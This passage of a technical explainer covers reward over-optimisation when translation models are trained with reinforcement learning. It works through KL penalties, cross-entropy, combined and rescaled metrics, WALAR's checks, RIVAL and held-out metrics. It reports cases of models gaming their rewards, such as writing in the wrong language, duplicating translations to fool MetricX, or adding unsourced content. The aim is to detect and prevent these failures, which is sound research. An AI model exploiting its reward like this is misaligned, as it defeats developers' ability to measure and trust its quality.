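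The five-output example shows why the weight matters. Suppose B, the output with the highest true quality, is the human reference, and the model trains with the captioning rule on a beam of two. Once the overrated output D has joined B on the beam, the reward adds $0.075(1-w)$ to D's logit at each update and takes the same amount from B's. Cross-entropy takes $w\,p_D$ from D's logit and adds $w(1-p_B)$ to B's. As the other outputs die out, the two forces balance at

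$$p_D = 0.075\,\frac{1-w}{w}$$

With $w = 0.3$, D's probability settles at 0.175 and true quality at 0.51, above the initial 0.423. If $w$ is below about 0.07, the formula gives a probability above 1, so there is no balance point and D's probability rises towards 1.

Cross-entropy also needs reference outputs, which developers may not have. It doesn't always stop the model from exploiting the reward, either. Hosking and Riedel kept a cross-entropy term in their loss, but human ratings of the generated questions still fell.

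### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Another common safeguard subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model from the expected reward. The best possible policy under this objective is

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the starting model, and a small one lets the reward dominate. In the five-output example, the best policy for $\beta = 1$ gives D a probability of 0.17 and has a true quality of 0.417. For $\beta = 0.2$, the probability of D rises to 0.50 and the true quality falls to 0.314. Both policies are worse than the starting model. In this example, the penalty can limit the loss of quality, but no value of $\beta$ makes the training worthwhile.

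The KL penalty is much stronger than cross-entropy against outputs that were initially very improbable. Suppose a translation model begins to write one stock review 90% of the time and otherwise translates as before. The reference translation keeps at least a tenth of its probability, so the cross-entropy of the whole sentence rises by at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, however long the sentence is. If the starting model gave the review a probability of $10^{-40}$, the KL divergence is about 83. The penalty is weak against bad outputs that the starting model already produced occasionally.

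### Why a beam gives the wrong divergence

The KL divergence is an average over outputs drawn from the current model, and training code usually estimates it from the candidates it already has. Liu and colleagues, in *Mending the Holes*, use a common estimate for a single output:

$$u - \ln u - 1, \qquad u = \frac{p_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

With random samples, $u$ averages to $\sum_y p_\theta \cdot p_{\text{init}}/p_\theta = 1$, so $u - 1$ averages to zero. The average of $-\ln u$ is the divergence, and adding $u - 1$ to $-\ln u$ keeps every estimate at or above zero without changing that average.

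Neither step works for a beam list, because the average gives every listed output the same weight, whatever its probability, and ignores outputs that are not on the list. As a result, $u$ no longer averages to 1, and the average of $-\ln u$ is not the divergence.

The table shows the size of the error in the five-output example after 51 updates, when the beam contains B (now at 0.703) and D (0.081).

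| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| True KL divergence | 0.49 |
| Mean of $u - \ln u - 1$ over the beam | 0.24 |
| Mean of $-\ln u$ over the beam | 0.32 |
| Mean of $-\ln u$, weighted by renormalised probability | 0.89 |
| Lower bound from grouping the missing outputs | 0.46 |

The last row treats all outputs off the list as a single output. If the list has total probability $P$ under the current model and $P_{\text{init}}$ under the starting model, then

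$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p_{\text{init},i}} \;+\; (1-P)\,\ln\frac{1-P}{1-P_{\text{init}}}$$

Grouping outputs can only hide differences between the two models, so the estimate never overstates how much they differ. The estimate requires no extra generation, but it is a weak lower bound when the list covers only 5% of the probability, as beams often do in translation.

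A simpler solution is to draw a few random samples for the penalty and use the beam only for the reward. This gives an unbiased estimate of the divergence but requires extra generation. A developer could also compare the two models' full next-token distributions at each position of each beam candidate. That comparison includes tokens that lead to sequences outside the beam, but it still covers only the prefixes in the beam. These options follow from the definition of the divergence, not from experiments with beam training.

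An exact penalty might not help either. After 51 updates, D is less probable than it was at the start, so moving back towards the starting model would make D more probable.

### When the penalty fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that errors become rarer only slowly as they grow. Suppose one output in a trillion has a reward of a million. A policy that produces such outputs once in 10,000 attempts gains 100 in expected reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.002. The other 9,999 outputs stay the same, so true quality hardly changes.

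They also prove that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. To see which case is realistic, they examined two reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the reward distributions looked approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. However, they think errors and quality are probably not independent in practice, so this proof may not apply.

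A bounded reward, such as BLEU, prevents the extreme failure but not ordinary exploitation of the reward. When Liu and colleagues trained the translation model LLaMAX on random samples, with the quality-estimation metric MetricX as the reward and a $\beta$ of 0.01, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%.

The grouping formula helps explain why the penalty did so little. If we group outputs only by whether they are in the right language, a shift of this size requires a divergence of just 2.1. At this weight, that adds a penalty of 0.021, while typical advantages in GRPO are around 1. The exploit required so little divergence because the starting model already made the same mistake fairly often.

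### Combining several metrics

An output that exploits one metric may score badly on another, so Yan and colleagues combined BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET in their beam experiments. Both combinations prevented the English-to-German collapse, and the outputs were again as varied as the human translations. With BLEURT and COMET as the reward, COMET and UniTE scores rose by about 14.5%. UniTE was not part of the reward, but it is so closely related to COMET that its rise is weak evidence of better translations.

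Adding a second reward does not always reduce over-optimisation of the first. In *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Song, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues trained a model on random samples to translate documents with XML markup, the tags that define a page's layout. Combining two rewards had roughly the average of their separate effects. Rewarding the model only for valid XML made both the translation and the structure worse, because an output can be valid XML without resembling the reference.

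The scale of each reward also matters. GRPO normally adds the rewards together and then standardises the sum, so the reward that varies most has the most influence. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. *MO-GRPO* standardises each reward separately before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_{m} \frac{r_{m,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_m)}{\mathrm{std}(r_m)}$$

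Here $r_{m,i}$ is the reward that metric $m$ gives to output $i$. Both correlations are then 0.71.

The table shows results for a Llama model trained to translate English into Chinese, with BLEURT and a readability score as rewards. The model could improve its readability score by not writing Chinese. In the last two columns, the readability reward included a large penalty for doing this. GPT-4o-mini judged how often each model's translation was better than the starting model's.

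| Training | Not in Chinese | Preferred to start | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Preferred to start, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 50% | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Rescaling stopped the exploit without anyone having to identify it first. Once the developers knew what was wrong, a direct penalty worked about as well. But rescaling gives every reward equal influence, which is a problem if one metric is much less reliable than another.

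Using more candidates made over-optimisation worse under ordinary GRPO. In English-to-Japanese translation, increasing the samples per input from two to six raised the readability score from 0.77 to 0.87 but lowered BLEURT from 0.67 to 0.64. With separate standardisation, both scores stayed almost constant.

All these tests used random samples. On a beam of near-identical candidates, dividing by the standard deviation would magnify trivial differences in every metric. With only two candidates, the advantages cancel whenever two metrics rank them in opposite orders, even if the scores differ hugely on one metric and barely on the other.

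### Closing known gaps in a metric

Liu and colleagues repaired the MetricX reward by adding checks for the failures they had seen. Their method, WALAR, trains on source sentences without reference translations. A translation in the wrong language receives −25, the lowest MetricX score. Any other translation receives its MetricX score plus 20 times a word-alignment score.

The alignment score matches source words with words of similar meaning in the translation. It falls if the translation leaves out source words or adds words that match nothing. The table shows how each check affects LLaMAX. Length is in tokens. The scores in spBLEU, a version of BLEU for many languages, are for translation out of the study's main test languages.

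| Reward | Wrong language | Length | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| WALAR | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human references | 0% | 62.0 | n/a | n/a |

The language check fixed the most obvious failure, but the translations remained too long and spBLEU stayed below its starting value. Adding word alignment corrected both. Human evaluators preferred WALAR's translations for 42% of Azerbaijani-to-Portuguese sentences and the original model's for 24%. For English-to-Kannada, they preferred WALAR's for 51% and the original model's for 10%.

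However, adding a check can create a new exploit. Word alignment gives high scores to words copied from the source, which encourages translations that mix two languages. The first language detector often missed these mixtures, so Liu and colleagues added a second tool that masks the copied words. In an early experiment, a much smaller model exploited MetricX by writing every translation twice. MetricX treated the second copy as a reference, which the first matched perfectly.

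The weight of the alignment score also needs tuning. On validation data, raising it from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71, but at 25 spBLEU fell to 16.66.

### Retraining the reward model

A learned reward becomes less reliable as the model's outputs become less like those the reward model was trained on. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from Chinese-to-English video subtitles. Its reward model learned to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those of a smaller Qwen model with 99.5% accuracy. As the Qwen model trained against it, the reward kept rising, but according to GPT-4o's ratings, the gap to GPT-4o's translations first narrowed and then widened again. The Qwen model had begun to add content that was not in the source.

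RIVAL alternates between training a reward model and a translation model. After each round, the reward model learns to rate the current translation model's new outputs below stronger translations. The reward model also trains on some translations from earlier rounds. The translation model then trains against the updated reward.

GPT-4o's average rating of the subtitles was 3.13 before training and 3.26, 3.68 and 3.53 after the first, second and third rounds. Ordinary fine-tuning on the stronger translations gave 3.46. Retraining helped, but the fall in the third round shows that it did not eliminate over-optimisation. The decline did not show up in the quality-estimation metric COMETKiwi, which rose from 66.27 to 66.49 in that round.

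Li and colleagues suspected that the preference reward left the model too much freedom, so for news translation they also trained the reward model to predict BLEU. From English to Chinese, BLEU fell over three rounds from 33.34 to 30.14 with the preference reward alone, but rose from 34.76 to 39.39 when the reward model also predicted BLEU. That gain is partly a result of rewarding BLEU, but COMETKiwi also ended slightly higher, at 72.60 compared with 71.91.

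These experiments used random samples. For beam training, the reward model would need to learn from current beam lists, because random samples rarely include the outputs it has to score.

### Metrics kept out of training

A developer can monitor a metric that is not part of the reward and stop training when it falls. This would have caught the over-optimisation of BLEURT in the beam experiments, where BLEU and COMET fell as BLEURT rose.

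Using a held-out metric to limit over-optimisation fails when the metric shares the reward's errors. Suppose a proxy reward is the sum of true quality, a shared error and an error of its own, all independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The held-out metric is the sum of true quality, the same shared error and a separate error. If the candidate with the highest proxy reward is chosen from 16 random ones, its proxy reward is on average 3.06 above the mean, and each of the three parts contributes 1.02. The held-out metric therefore rises by 2.04, twice as much as true quality.

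In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in translation and called it metric interference. They generated 20 random translations of each sentence and returned the one that COMET rated highest on average, using the others as references. They did not train against a metric. The table compares the results with greedy decoding for English to Chinese.

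| Metric | Greedy decoding | Chosen by COMET |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 |
| COMETKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 |
| xCOMET | 87.27 | 87.95 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 |
| chrF (matching characters) | 43.23 | 39.75 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 |

The COMET result was an improvement according to xCOMET but a substantial loss according to BLEU. Comparisons of individual sentences showed that COMET overstated the gains relative to both chrF and human ratings. Choosing by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less. Pombal and colleagues attribute the overlap between metrics to similar training data and network designs.

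A metric from a different family is therefore a better check, but when it disagrees with the reward metric, either could be wrong. BLEU, for example, penalises good synonyms. Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations by systems that COMET did not influence. The predicted score then replaces the inflated one. On human-judged translations, MINTADJUST ranked systems more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. Pombal and colleagues tested it on selection among samples, not on models trained with reinforcement learning, and it can't correct an error that all the metrics share.

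Language models used as judges have the same weakness. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge model Prometheus 2 to choose Chinese-to-English translations, the average Prometheus 2 rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78. The subtitle results for RIVAL need similar caution, because GPT-4o both wrote the stronger translations and rated the outputs.

### Checking the outputs directly

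Simple checks can detect some failures without a quality metric. Counting repeated sentences would have exposed the repetition in the hotel reviews, and a language detector can find translations in the wrong language. A large change in average length is another warning sign. These checks find only the kinds of failure the developer thought to look for.

Human ratings can reveal unexpected failures, but they are expensive and small samples are imprecise. With 100 comparisons, a preference rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. An exploit that affects 1% of outputs is absent from a random sample of 100 about 37% of the time.

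Raters should read more than the most probable output in the beam. In the five-output example, D enters the beam after 51 updates but becomes the most probable output only after 66. True quality is already falling during those 15 updates, but a rater who reads only the most probable output would still see B. Reading the candidate with the highest reward in each beam would reveal D as soon as it enters.
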